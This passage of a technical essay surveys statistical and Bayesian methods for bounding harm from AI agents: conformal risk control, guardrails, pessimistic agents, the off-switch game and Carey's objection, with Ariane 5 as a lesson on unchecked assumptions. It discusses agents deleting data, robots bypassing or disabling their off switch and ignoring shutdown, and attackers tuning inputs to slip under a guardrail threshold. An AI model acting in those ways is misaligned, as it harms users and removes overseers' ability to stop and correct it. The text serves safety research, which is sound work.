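The 90% follows from a counting argument that assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new case doesn't change their joint probability. The new volume's score is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has an 18/20 chance of being among the lowest 18. The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or calibrated. A poor model still gets 90% coverage, but its sets are larger and less useful.

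This coverage is an average over possible calibration sets and over new cases. Any particular calibration set may therefore give lower coverage. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that actual coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. Coverage can also differ between groups of cases. In their example, group A is 90% of the population and group B is 10%, so prediction sets that always contain the right answer for A and never for B have exactly 90% coverage. Similarly, if 90% of the volumes an agent handles are staging and 10% are production, it could meet a 90% target while being wrong about every production volume.

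A guarantee for every individual case is impossible in general without further assumptions. An engineer can instead calibrate separately for each group, or for each possible right answer, which gives an average guarantee within each. This requires enough examples of every group, and production volumes may have the fewest.

### Conformal risk control

Prediction sets treat all misses alike. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss with a known maximum, provided that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. Applied to actions with losses between 0 and 1, the rule is to choose the most permissive threshold for which

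(total loss from the calibration actions it lets through + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target.

Here n counts the calibration actions, including those the threshold would hold back. The added 1 is the worst possible loss, assumed for the next, unseen action. If the average loss over all n + 1 actions is still within the target, exchangeability implies that the expected loss of the next action is too. With 999 calibration actions and a target of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful ones.

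The table compares how many cases each method needs if none of them shows any harm.

| Target | Hoeffding margin (K = 20, δ = 0.1) | Rule of three (95%) | Conformal risk control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26,500 | 300 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2.65 million | 3,000 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 265 million | 30,000 | 9,999 |

Conformal risk control needs so few cases partly because its guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the guarantee is an expectation over both the calibration data and the new case. In one example by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the method marked polyps in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of the polyp's area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, but the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many splits exceeded the target. By contrast, under the Hoeffding rule, the probability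 of drawing a calibration set that leads to an error rate above the target is at most δ.

The formula limits harmful executions as a share of all proposed actions, whereas selective risk measures them as a share of executed actions. If an agent proposes 1,000 actions, executes 100 and does harm with 10, the first figure is 1% and the second is 10%.

The condition that more caution never increases the loss can fail for agents, because holding back an action sometimes causes harm. For instance, blocking a backup makes a later deletion worse. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Their remedy replaces each case's loss at a given threshold with its worst loss at that or any more cautious threshold. This restores the guarantee but may force the system to abstain far more often. *Conformal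 Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) contrasts this remedy with a milder correction to the average loss, whose guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity.

### KnowNo: robots that ask when the set has two options

Someone tells a kitchen robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) used conformal prediction to decide when a robot in this position should ask for help. They describe their method, KnowNo, as the first to apply conformal prediction to planning with a language model.

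The language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and a program adds "E) an option not listed here". The model then chooses a letter. Its probabilities for the five letters are the confidence scores, which avoids penalizing longer answers for their lower token probabilities. Conformal calibration turns these scores into a prediction set. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains more, the robot asks a person to choose among them, and the person stops the robot if the right option is missing. A wrong plan can then go ahead only when the right option is outside the set, so 85% coverage gives a plan success rate of at least 85%, provided the person always answers correctly.

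In a plan with several steps, what the robot does at one step changes what it sees at the next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence of steps as a single calibration case, whose score depends on the lowest probability that the model gave to the right option at any step. A threshold that admits that option also admits the right option at every other step, so the guarantee covers the complete plan.

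The calibration set had 400 examples, which took about 1.5 hours to label for single-step tasks and 4 hours for multi-step ones. Adjusting the threshold made the guarantee hold for 99% of possible calibration sets, not just on average over them.

In simulation, a robot arm moved blocks and bowls according to instructions that were vague about an object's name, a number ("a few blocks") or a position. With 200 trials per setting and a target of 85%, KnowNo stayed closer to the target than the alternatives. These included asking the model directly whether it was certain, and using an ensemble of 20 prompts, which took 20 times as much computation.

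Two tests used real robots. In the first, an arm sorted three toy foods according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model could see. In the second, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of raw probability until their total passes a chosen level. Ren and colleagues tuned that level in simulation to match KnowNo's plan success, so that they could compare how often each method had to ask for help.

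| Test and method | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting (target 75%), KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% |
| Sorting, no questions | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen (target 85%), KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no questions | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo roughly doubled the completion rate in the sorting test, but the robot asked at least one question in 92% of the trials. That is a lot of help for sorting three toys, though the tasks were deliberately ambiguous. In the kitchen test, the plans met the 85% target but the task completion rate did not, because the guarantee assumes that the robot perceives its surroundings correctly and can carry out the plan.

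The claim that coverage does not depend on the model's quality was tested by replacing the main language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards answer options D and E. KnowNo still met the target, with 87% of plans correct, but the rate at which it asked questions rose from 67% to 86%.

### Guarantees for software agents

A phone agent can tap anywhere on any screen, so a list of five options is impractical. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead scores the one action the agent proposes. A trained model, the Guardian, estimates the risk of that tap or text entry on the current screen, and conformal risk control sets the threshold for executing it. A second model examines each rejected action and recommends asking the user, reconsidering or aborting.

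On 150 tasks with a built-in danger, such as a payment to the wrong recipient, CORA handled 80% of tasks correctly, against 44% for AutoGLM, an agent without such a controller. CORA's harm rate was 4.37%, slightly above AutoGLM's 3.58%. An agent can have a low harm rate because it gives up early, which is how Feng and colleagues explain GPT-5's 0.40%, so the comparison does not establish whether the controller increased or reduced harm. On MobileRisk, a separate benchmark, CORA caught 76% of the risky cases but also flagged 54% of the safe ones.

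Feng and colleagues say that a setting of 1% ensures that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. Their formula gives a weaker limit, that harmful executions make up at most 1% of all proposals. The 150 tasks also came from outside the calibration data by design, which makes the test stricter but means that the conformal guarantee does not apply to it.

Other work applies the guarantee to whole runs instead of single actions. If each of five steps has a 95% prediction set, Boole's inequality guarantees only 75% coverage across all five. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) addresses this problem for software that first classifies network traffic and then identifies the attack technique. It applies when engineers have calibrated each step separately and cannot recalibrate them jointly.

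*ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) treats each complete run as one calibration example, as KnowNo did, but for agents that retrieve documents and call tools. Each step gets a risk score between 0 and 1, and the run's score is 1 minus the product of (1 − step score) over all steps. Three steps at 0.1 therefore give a run score of about 0.27. Conformal risk control then sets the highest run score that the system may accept. The steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because only the runs have to be exchangeable.

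They also show that checking only the final answer is not enough, because an answer may look fine even when it rests on a wrong document or a faulty tool result. A threshold set on visible errors in answers does not limit these hidden failures. In their experiments, calibration on whole runs kept the risk of accepted runs below the target, while calibration on final answers could miss failures in retrieval and tool use.

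The loss in their formula is zero whenever the system intervenes. This suits an agent that answers questions, since a withheld answer misleads nobody. But if an agent deletes a database at step 3 and an alarm stops it at step 5, the loss is still zero. An agent that can take irreversible actions needs a loss that includes damage done before the stop.

### Dependence, drift and attackers

The Hoeffding rule requires independent records, but errors can cluster within runs, as they did in the household tasks that Lin and colleagues studied. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept one randomly chosen action from each calibration run, which discards 95% of the data if each run has 20 actions. The resulting limit also applies to an average action, not to a whole run. With a limit of 0.5% per action, the chance of at least one failure in 20 actions could be as high as 10%.

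Calibrating only once works poorly for a system that keeps learning. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) consider a language model that an organization updates while using it. The updates break the exchangeability assumption behind methods calibrated in advance, and most methods that adapt during use control only long-run averages. Khosravi and Huo's method instead keeps a running test for each candidate threshold.

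The betting test that Kotte describes starts with a stake of 1 and, after each action, multiplies it by 1 + κ(α − r), where r is the observed loss, α the target and κ the size of the bet, chosen beforehand. Losses below the target make the stake grow. If the true risk is at or above the target, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. With a target of 1%, δ = 0.1 and Kotte's largest bet, κ = 0.5, about 460 harmless actions bring the stake to 1/δ = 10. The operator may check the stake after every action without weakening the test, but must learn each action's true outcome.

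Kotte also applied thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another on which the model's error rate was above the target. These thresholds missed the target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that adjusts the threshold after each observed result also missed it in 14 transfers at every setting tried, but it reduced violations from 60% to 4% when change was gradual. A betting monitor given the outcome of every case, including the withheld ones, correctly approved none of the 16 transfers.

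Opoku and Banahene also handle drift by giving more weight to calibration runs that resemble the current one. They report an effective sample size along with the result. If ten of 1,000 runs carry nearly all the weight, the threshold is based on about ten runs. Detecting drift is a task for runtime monitors.

Attackers are harder to deal with because they choose their inputs. A calibration set of ordinary requests is not exchangeable with messages written to make a harmful action look safe, and an attacker who can observe the system's responses may search for inputs that pass just under the threshold. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) addresses part of the problem. An acceptable average error rate across all the fields of a tool call can hide errors in the few that matter, such as the recipient, the account or the credential, so the method calibrates each type of field separately. It also calibrates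 on attack cases alone, so its guarantee does not depend on how common attacks are, but new attacks must still resemble those in the calibration set. When conditions change and the thresholds stay fixed, the paper reports measured error rates without claiming a guarantee.

### Rare disasters and harmful right answers

The calibration data may contain no failures for the actions that matter most. If one proposed action in 10,000 is catastrophic, a calibration set of 1,000 actions has about a 90% chance of containing no catastrophe. The threshold then depends entirely on lesser errors, and it protects against the catastrophe only if the risk score ranks it high. Showing by testing alone that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure. Even if the data include catastrophes, a limit that counts only whether harm occurred treats a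 deleted database the same as a wrong tap, unless someone weights the losses by severity.

Coverage concerns whether the prediction set contains the option that a person labelled as right, but that option can still do damage that the person didn't know about. Suppose an agent at PocketOS had asked which volume to remove, and the set had contained only the correct staging volume. Deleting it would still have destroyed any backups that Railway kept inside it, and none of the options mentioned those backups.

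## Bounding harm when several models of the world fit the data

The limits in the previous section come from records of past actions, so they provide little information about a disaster that has not happened yet. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues start instead from hypotheses about how the world works. When an agent proposes an action, a separate program called a guardrail computes the probability of harm under each hypothesis that still fits the data. It uses these probabilities to derive an upper bound on the true probability of harm, and rejects the action if the bound exceeds a set limit. Bengio and colleagues presented the work at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

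The hypotheses are like a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote can give the wrong answer if that member is outvoted. Using the committee's highest risk estimate avoids this problem, but one member with an implausible theory can then block every action, so the guardrail also has to account for how plausible each theory is.

### A worked example

In this invented example, an agent proposes to delete a storage volume. Three hypotheses fit the agent's data, each with a posterior weight (its probability given the data).

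| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of harm | Weight × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated staging copy | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Other tests depend on the volume | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.0018 |
| The volume holds live data | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The last column adds up to 0.0087, the average risk, while the worst case is 0.6. If the guardrail ignores hypotheses with a weight below 0.05, it excludes "live data" and the worst case falls to 0.02, so the choice of cut-off determines what the agent may do.

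| Rule | Estimated risk | With a 1% limit | With a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.0087 | Allow | Allow |
| Worst case, ignoring weights below 0.05 | 0.02 | Reject | Allow |
| Worst case over all three | 0.6 | Reject | Reject |

If the weights are accurate, the average is the right forecast. About nine of 1,000 such deletions would do harm, and a guardrail that rejected them all would also block about 991 harmless ones. But the average depends heavily on a small weight that is hard to estimate. If the correct weight for "live data" were 0.10, with the extra weight taken from "isolated staging copy", the average would be 6.3%. The worst case over all three hypotheses would still be 60%, because it doesn't depend on the weights as long as the dangerous hypothesis stays in the set. Using the worst case therefore protects against errors in the weights, but it also blocks harmless work.

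More evidence can lower the bound on harm. Suppose a lookup would show a warning with 95% probability if the volume held live data, and never otherwise. If no warning appears, the weight of the "live data" model falls to about 0.0005. A cut-off of 0.001 would then exclude that model, and the worst case would drop from 0.6 to 0.02.

### Two theorems

The simpler of the two results assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It also assumes that the hypotheses are countable (they can be numbered), that no two make identical predictions, and that the true one is in the set with a prior weight above zero. Under these conditions, the posterior weight of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as data accumulate, so after some number of observations, N, it is larger than any other weight.

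The guardrail then selects the hypothesis with the largest product of weight and harm probability. This is the "cautious but plausible" hypothesis, and its harm probability is the bound. The proof takes one line. Write w and h for the weight and harm probability of the selected hypothesis, and w\* and h\* for those of the true one. Since w\* is the largest weight and the selected product is the largest product,

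w\* × h ≥ w × h ≥ w\* × h\*.

Dividing by w\* gives h ≥ h\*, so the true harm probability cannot exceed the bound. In the deletion example, the largest product, 0.006, comes from "live data", so the bound is 0.6.

The theorem proves that N exists but does not give its size, so an operator cannot tell whether the bound holds yet. The independence assumption is also unrealistic for an agent whose actions affect what it observes next.

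The general result drops both independence and the requirement that the hypotheses differ. The weight of the true hypothesis then need not approach 1, because a rival may predict the same observations for ever. However, with probability at least 1 − δ, the weight never falls below δ times its starting value. This follows by the same argument as for the betting test described earlier, because 1 divided by the weight, like the stake in that test, does not grow on average when the true hypothesis generates the data.

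The guardrail can rank the hypotheses by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true hypothesis is always among those kept. In that case, the highest harm probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to an action is, at every time, an upper bound on that action's true harm probability.

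Suppose the three hypotheses in the example started with equal weights of 1/3. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05/3, or 0.0167. A value of 0.016 still excludes "live data", and the bound is 0.02. For 99% confidence, α must be below 0.0033, so the set includes "live data" and the bound rises to 0.6. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, 95% confidence would require an α below 0.00000005, and the set could contain very strange theories. When the starting weights are unequal, nobody can confirm that α is small enough, because the prior weight of the true hypothesis is unknown.

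### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated bandit, a gambling machine whose arms pay out at different, unknown rates. Each of its ten arms has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden string of ten binary digits determines which features raise the average payout. The agent starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible strings and updates the weights after every pull. A payout above a set level makes the machine explode and ends the episode, so the best-paying arms are also the most dangerous. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes of at most 25 pulls each.

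The experiment compared the two worst-case rules with the plain average and with a "cheating" guardrail that used the true hypothesis. With a strict limit on risk, there were no explosions under the average and almost none under the cheating guardrail. With a limit of 10% per pull, many episodes ended in an explosion even under the cheating guardrail, because 25 pulls at 10% risk each give a 93% chance of at least one explosion.

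The general rule's results depended strongly on α. When α was near 1, the rule rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. It rejected almost everything when α was near 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, it did slightly better or slightly worse than the plain average. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions the bandit violates, was about as cautious as the general rule with a low α.

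Overall, the bounds held more often than the theorem requires. But with a large α, the rule made errors where they mattered, usually underestimating the risk of actions whose true harm probability was 50%. For 95% confidence with 1,024 equally weighted hypotheses, α would have to be below 0.00005, well within the range where the agent does almost nothing.

So this test does not show that the worst-case rule is better than averaging. The test also favoured averaging, because the hidden string came from the same uniform distribution the agent used as its prior. Worst-case reasoning is meant for cases where the prior is wrong, and the simulation did not include any.

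### If the true hypothesis is missing

*Realizability* is the condition that the true hypothesis belongs to the set under consideration. Bengio and colleagues illustrate its importance with a fair coin and an agent that considers only two hypotheses, one biased towards heads and the other equally biased towards tails. If the biases are 70%, a result of 55 heads in 100 tosses, which is ordinary for a fair coin, makes the heads hypothesis about 4,800 times as probable as the tails hypothesis. A later run of tails reverses this, so the posterior never settles and often strongly favours one hypothesis, even though both are false.

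The calculation doesn't reveal the gap, just as it doesn't reveal an unlisted assumption. Bengio and colleagues point out that, for independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. That helps with ordinary predictions, but the closest hypothesis may be accurate about everything except the rare event that causes the harm.

Another reply is to make the set of hypotheses so large that it almost certainly includes the true one, but this makes the computation harder. Computing an exact posterior is already infeasible for realistic sets, and finding the worst plausible hypothesis is even harder. A program that approximates the posterior with 100 random samples has a 37% chance of missing a hypothesis with a weight of 0.01, and the hypothesis that matters in the deletion example has that weight.

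In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio proposes amortized inference, training a neural network in advance to estimate the posterior quickly. He argues that with more computing power these estimates can approach the true posterior, so safety could improve as AI systems grow. He also lists the effect of estimation errors as an open problem. An agent that searches for high-reward actions may find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

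### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020) build the caution into the agent itself in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent ranks its world-models by posterior weight and keeps the most probable ones until their combined weight exceeds a share β of the total. It then chooses the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. In the deletion example, a β of 0.95 would keep the two most probable hypotheses and a β of 0.995 would keep all three.

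Pessimism alone would discourage the agent from trying anything new, so it can defer to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posteriors and calculates the reward the mentor would get under them. The mentor takes over if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent gets at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor approaches zero.

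Their safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened before, such as the loss of a particular database. If the set of world-models is rich enough, it includes a copy of the true model that is identical until the event and pays zero reward for ever afterwards. No observation made before the event can separate the two, so the ratio of their weights stays constant. While the copy remains among the models the agent keeps, every plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor. If v is the copy's prior weight, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

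(1 − β)/v.

If v is one in a million, keeping this probability below 5% requires a β above 0.99999995.

The designers never have to describe the event, which is an advantage over a guardrail that needs a definition of harm, but the agent avoids harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones. The theorem also protects only against first occurrences, because once the event has happened and rewards continue, the data rule out the copy. It does not protect against a mentor who causes the event by mistake.

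The theorem still requires realizability. Cohen and Hutter can make that assumption very mild by including every world-model that a computer could simulate, but they acknowledge that this makes the agent intractable, and they offer it as a guide for approximations. They also cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

### Treating the stated goal as evidence

A guardrail must specify what counts as harm. Bengio and colleagues represent harm as a yes-or-no event and suggest that people could describe it in ordinary language, with the posterior covering several interpretations of the description. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea earlier to goals. Designers usually give a robot a reward function, a formula that scores its behaviour. The paper treats this formula as evidence about what the designer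 wanted, not as the definition of it.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass, and her reward formula leaves out lava because the maps contain none. Any penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour on those maps, so the formula gives no information about how bad lava is. The method assigns high probability to reward functions under which Alice's formula would have produced good behaviour in training. It then samples reward functions from this posterior and plans for the worst case among them. Planning for the expected reward would discard the uncertainty, because it gives the same plan as using the average of the candidate reward functions.

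On test maps that were 5% lava, a robot that took the designer's formula literally entered lava more often than one that used inverse reward design. This was also true when the robots had only 50 raw measurements for each square and no lava indicator. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target, which misled the literal robot. The labelling also made it harder for the other robot to infer from the raw measurements which reward functions fitted the formula, and therefore how uncertain to be about lava.

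Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that plans for the worst case avoids an unfamiliar pot of gold as readily as lava. They expect the remedy will be to use the posterior to ask the designer questions. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, such as the value of staying put, because otherwise an arbitrary choice of where to set zero reward can change the plan. The prior must also give some weight to a reward function close to the true one. Their reward functions are weighted sums of features, so if the robot described terrain only by its red, green and blue values, there might be no sum that captured what the designer wants.

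Later work relaxed some details but kept this foundation. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) still assumes a prior over reward functions and a posterior that is feasible to approximate. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to plan cautiously, including planning for the worst case in each state and comparing with a baseline.

Even with a clear definition of harm, the system needs a way to learn that harm has occurred. The hypotheses "harm happened" and "the log recorded harm" predict the same data as long as the log works, so collecting more of that data cannot distinguish them. Bengio and colleagues show that a cautious enough guardrail keeps both hypotheses under consideration. It can then reject a first attempt to tamper with the log, provided that its definition of harm includes tampering.

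Some definitions of what is forbidden also make perfect enforcement impossible. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a language model that can produce any finite text, a program can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if an algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids. If no such algorithm exists, a program that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones. The proof gives no error rates and does not rule out a probabilistic guardrail that sometimes makes mistakes.

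### The off-switch game

If an agent can disable its guardrail or its off switch, its own incentives matter as well. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot whose objective is to do what is best for a person can act immediately without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth 10 points to her with probability 0.9 and −50 with probability 0.1 (invented figures). Acting at once is worth 4 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and she knows the action's value, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 9. The difference of 5 points is the robot's incentive to leave the switch alone. In general, with U for the value of the action,

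average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0),

so waiting for a rational person is never worse. It is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to both a positive and a negative U.

The robot can still have an incentive to wait for her decision if she sometimes makes mistakes. In this example, waiting remains the best option until her probability of choosing wrongly reaches 36%, assuming that probability is the same for good and bad actions. But if the robot is certain that the action is worth 10 points, any chance that she will wrongly press the switch makes bypassing her the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not give the child an off switch.

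Making the robot as uncertain as possible would leave it unable to identify useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the accurate posterior, and that extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

*The Off-Switch Game* also notes that its result may not hold if the robot can learn the action's value from another source, because the robot might disable the switch, learn the value and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) adds another exception, using the example of an agent that helps a person delete files. The agent knows which version of the operating system its code suits, but only the person knows which version is running. Even if the person is perfectly rational, it can be optimal for the agent to run some code without asking.

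### Carey's objection

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) argues that the incentive to defer disappears when it is most needed. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game. In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error and the robot scores the bad outcome as +54.

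The faulty robot is still uncertain which outcome it will get, but it is certain what to do, because 2 and 54 both exceed 1. The person's instructions cannot change its choice, so it ignores a command to shut down. This happens in 5% of games and loses 50 points each time, an average of 2.5 points per game. Nobody can gain more than 2 points in a game, so the average result is negative whatever the person does. Carey writes that a trivial change to the example would produce the same failure from a wrong prior.

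The objection also applies to the guardrail. If the prior gives "live data" a weight of zero, no observation can raise it, and neither the average nor any worst-case rule will detect the danger.

Milli and others propose that the agent obey at first and test whether its model predicts the person's instructions. If the predictions are poor, it defers permanently. Carey's counterexample is an agent that cannot distinguish two actions. It records both as the same action, so its predictions look perfect, but once it acts on its own it always performs the worse one. If the better action is shutting down, the agent passes the test and still fails to shut down.

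*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions under which a value-learning agent obeys a shutdown request. The person must never request shutdown needlessly, and the agent must know what the person has observed. The second condition is hard to meet, because an operator may request shutdown precisely because she has seen something the agent has not. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the robot to keep its off switch, but Carey's example shows that it is not sufficient.

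Carey proposes a small, verified module that shuts the system down on command even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. In his example, building in obedience to the shutdown command makes the average score positive again, at 0.9 points. The benefit disappears if the robot can avoid the situation in which the command works, so the robot must also have no incentive to remove or bypass the module.

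*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all the usual requirements for safe shutdown in every environment of a broad class. It therefore ranks separate safety objectives above the task reward, so the task reward affects only the choices that those objectives leave open. Shutdown then depends less on the agent's doubt about its goal, but someone still has to specify the safety objectives correctly. For an agent in use today, Carey's argument is a good reason to keep the off switch outside the agent's control.

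### Work towards a usable guardrail

LawZero, a research organization that Bengio co-leads, is trying to build a predictor for such a guardrail. Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes an AI that has no goals of its own and estimates the probability that a statement is true given other statements. A guardrail could use it to estimate how likely an untrusted agent's proposed action is to cause harm. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that a neural network could learn to estimate these probabilities through a training objective that is lowest for the Bayesian predictor. Training may not reach that minimum, so estimation error remains a problem.

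*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out LawZero's theory in more detail. Its guardrail withholds a prediction if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by at least a set amount. This measure takes into account the risks of withholding. If releasing a prediction carries a 0.87% chance of harm, the log-odds rise by 2.2 when withholding it carries a 0.1% chance, but by only 0.56 when withholding it carries a 0.5% chance.

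The paper's theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor that raises the odds of harm too far when used with the guardrail. The 2024 proofs left this question open because they take the posterior as given. There appears to be no published test of the cautious-hypothesis rule on an agent with real tools, and the exploding bandit was small enough for the researchers to compute every posterior exactly.

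## Recording assumptions so that they can be checked

The error limits and bounds described so far depend on conditions that the calculations cannot test, such as whether a credential gives access only to staging. Engineers write these conditions down so that someone can check them later. But an assumption can go unchecked even after several organizations have discussed and agreed on it.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

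Europe's Ariane 5 rocket first flew on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off its path, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software inherited from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The rocket carried two identical inertial reference units, which measured its orientation and movement. One software function calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity. It then converted this value, as BTW Media explains, from a 64-bit number to a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 reached much higher horizontal velocities early in its flight than Ariane 4 had, so the value exceeded this limit and the conversion caused an error. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error. Both units did so almost simultaneously,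 and the rocket lost its guidance.

The function had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. On Ariane 4, it kept running for 50 seconds so that a launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. This happened once, in 1989. The project kept the function on Ariane 5 so that the two rockets would share software, presumably because changing software that worked well seemed unwise.

Engineers had looked for this type of error and found seven variables at risk, of which they protected four. They left out the other three, including the horizontal bias, because the computer had a workload target of 80% and these values seemed to be physically limited or to have a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification. The source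 code gave no reason for the decision, and with so much other documentation the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

A ground test could have exposed the fault by feeding a unit simulated acceleration signals while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. Nobody ran this test for the Ariane 5 trajectory because the specification did not include it. Simulations of the complete flight used software in place of the real units. The Board considered the technical arguments for this valid but saw a definite risk in assuming that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment.

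The second unit gave no protection either, because it ran the same software and received the same inputs as the first. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, which usually leave a spare working. The Board wanted every mission-critical device to come with a declaration of its operational restrictions, which would have revealed the conflict with the new trajectory.

### Contracts and operating conditions

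An *assume-guarantee contract* is a formal version of such a declaration. It pairs an assumption A about a component's environment with a guarantee G about the component's behaviour. The component satisfies the contract if G holds in every environment where A holds, so the contract guarantees nothing when A is false. For the inertial unit, A could be "the horizontal bias stays between −32,768 and 32,767", and G could be "the unit supplies valid orientation data throughout the flight".

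An engineer who combines components has to show that each component's assumptions follow from what the rest of the system guarantees, and someone has to check those assumptions again when an old component moves to a new environment. Ariane 4's trajectory kept the horizontal bias within range and Ariane 5's did not, so comparing two numbers would have revealed the problem. Under the same method, a new component can safely replace an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees no less.

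*Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane* (Jézéquel and Meyer, 1997) argued that an explicit precondition on the conversion would probably have led the project to find the error. Ken Garlington, a software engineer, objected that a precondition helps only if people review or test it against the right data, and the project had left out the trajectory. His objection seems right for this case, because a written contract gives a reviewer something to compare with the trajectory but doesn't supply the trajectory itself.

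In contract terms, the PocketOS deletion involved two assumptions that nothing guaranteed. The server relied on the token as proof of authority, and the agent apparently relied on the deletion affecting only staging.

For a vehicle, the assumption part of the contract is its *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to drive itself. SAE International's standard J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, includes geography, weather, time of day and road characteristics among these conditions. A hypothetical shuttle's domain might be mapped roads in one town, speeds up to 40 km/h, daylight, no snow, and less than 2.5 mm of rain an hour. The rain limit has to be a number because "light rain" has no exact boundary that an engineer could test or a sensor could detect.

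The domain also determines which tests count as evidence. Ten thousand trips in dry weather are weak evidence about driving on a wet road, and separate trips in rain and with a low sun do not test driving on a wet road with a low sun. A software agent could have a similar domain, such as two named code repositories and the staging environment, with no customer data, during working hours when an engineer is on call.

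### Retracting an assumption by hand

Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a way to track which of a system's conclusions fail when an assumption turns out to be false. Contracts and operating domains do not show this. A truth maintenance system (TMS) records the reasons for each conclusion a reasoning system draws. Earlier ones, such as Jon Doyle's from 1979, maintained one consistent set of beliefs at a time. De Kleer's attaches a *label* to every conclusion, listing each minimal set of assumptions that supports it.

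Suppose an agent is considering whether to delete a volume and makes three assumptions:

- N: the volume's name, which contains "staging", is accurate.
- T: the token works only in staging.
- B: a backup exists outside the volume.

The agent reasons that the command cannot destroy live data if the volume belongs to staging or the token cannot reach production. It considers the deletion acceptable if live data is safe and a mistake could be undone. The table shows the labels at the start and after two discoveries.

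| Conclusion | At the start | T is false | B is also false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The volume belongs to staging | {N} | {N} | {N} |
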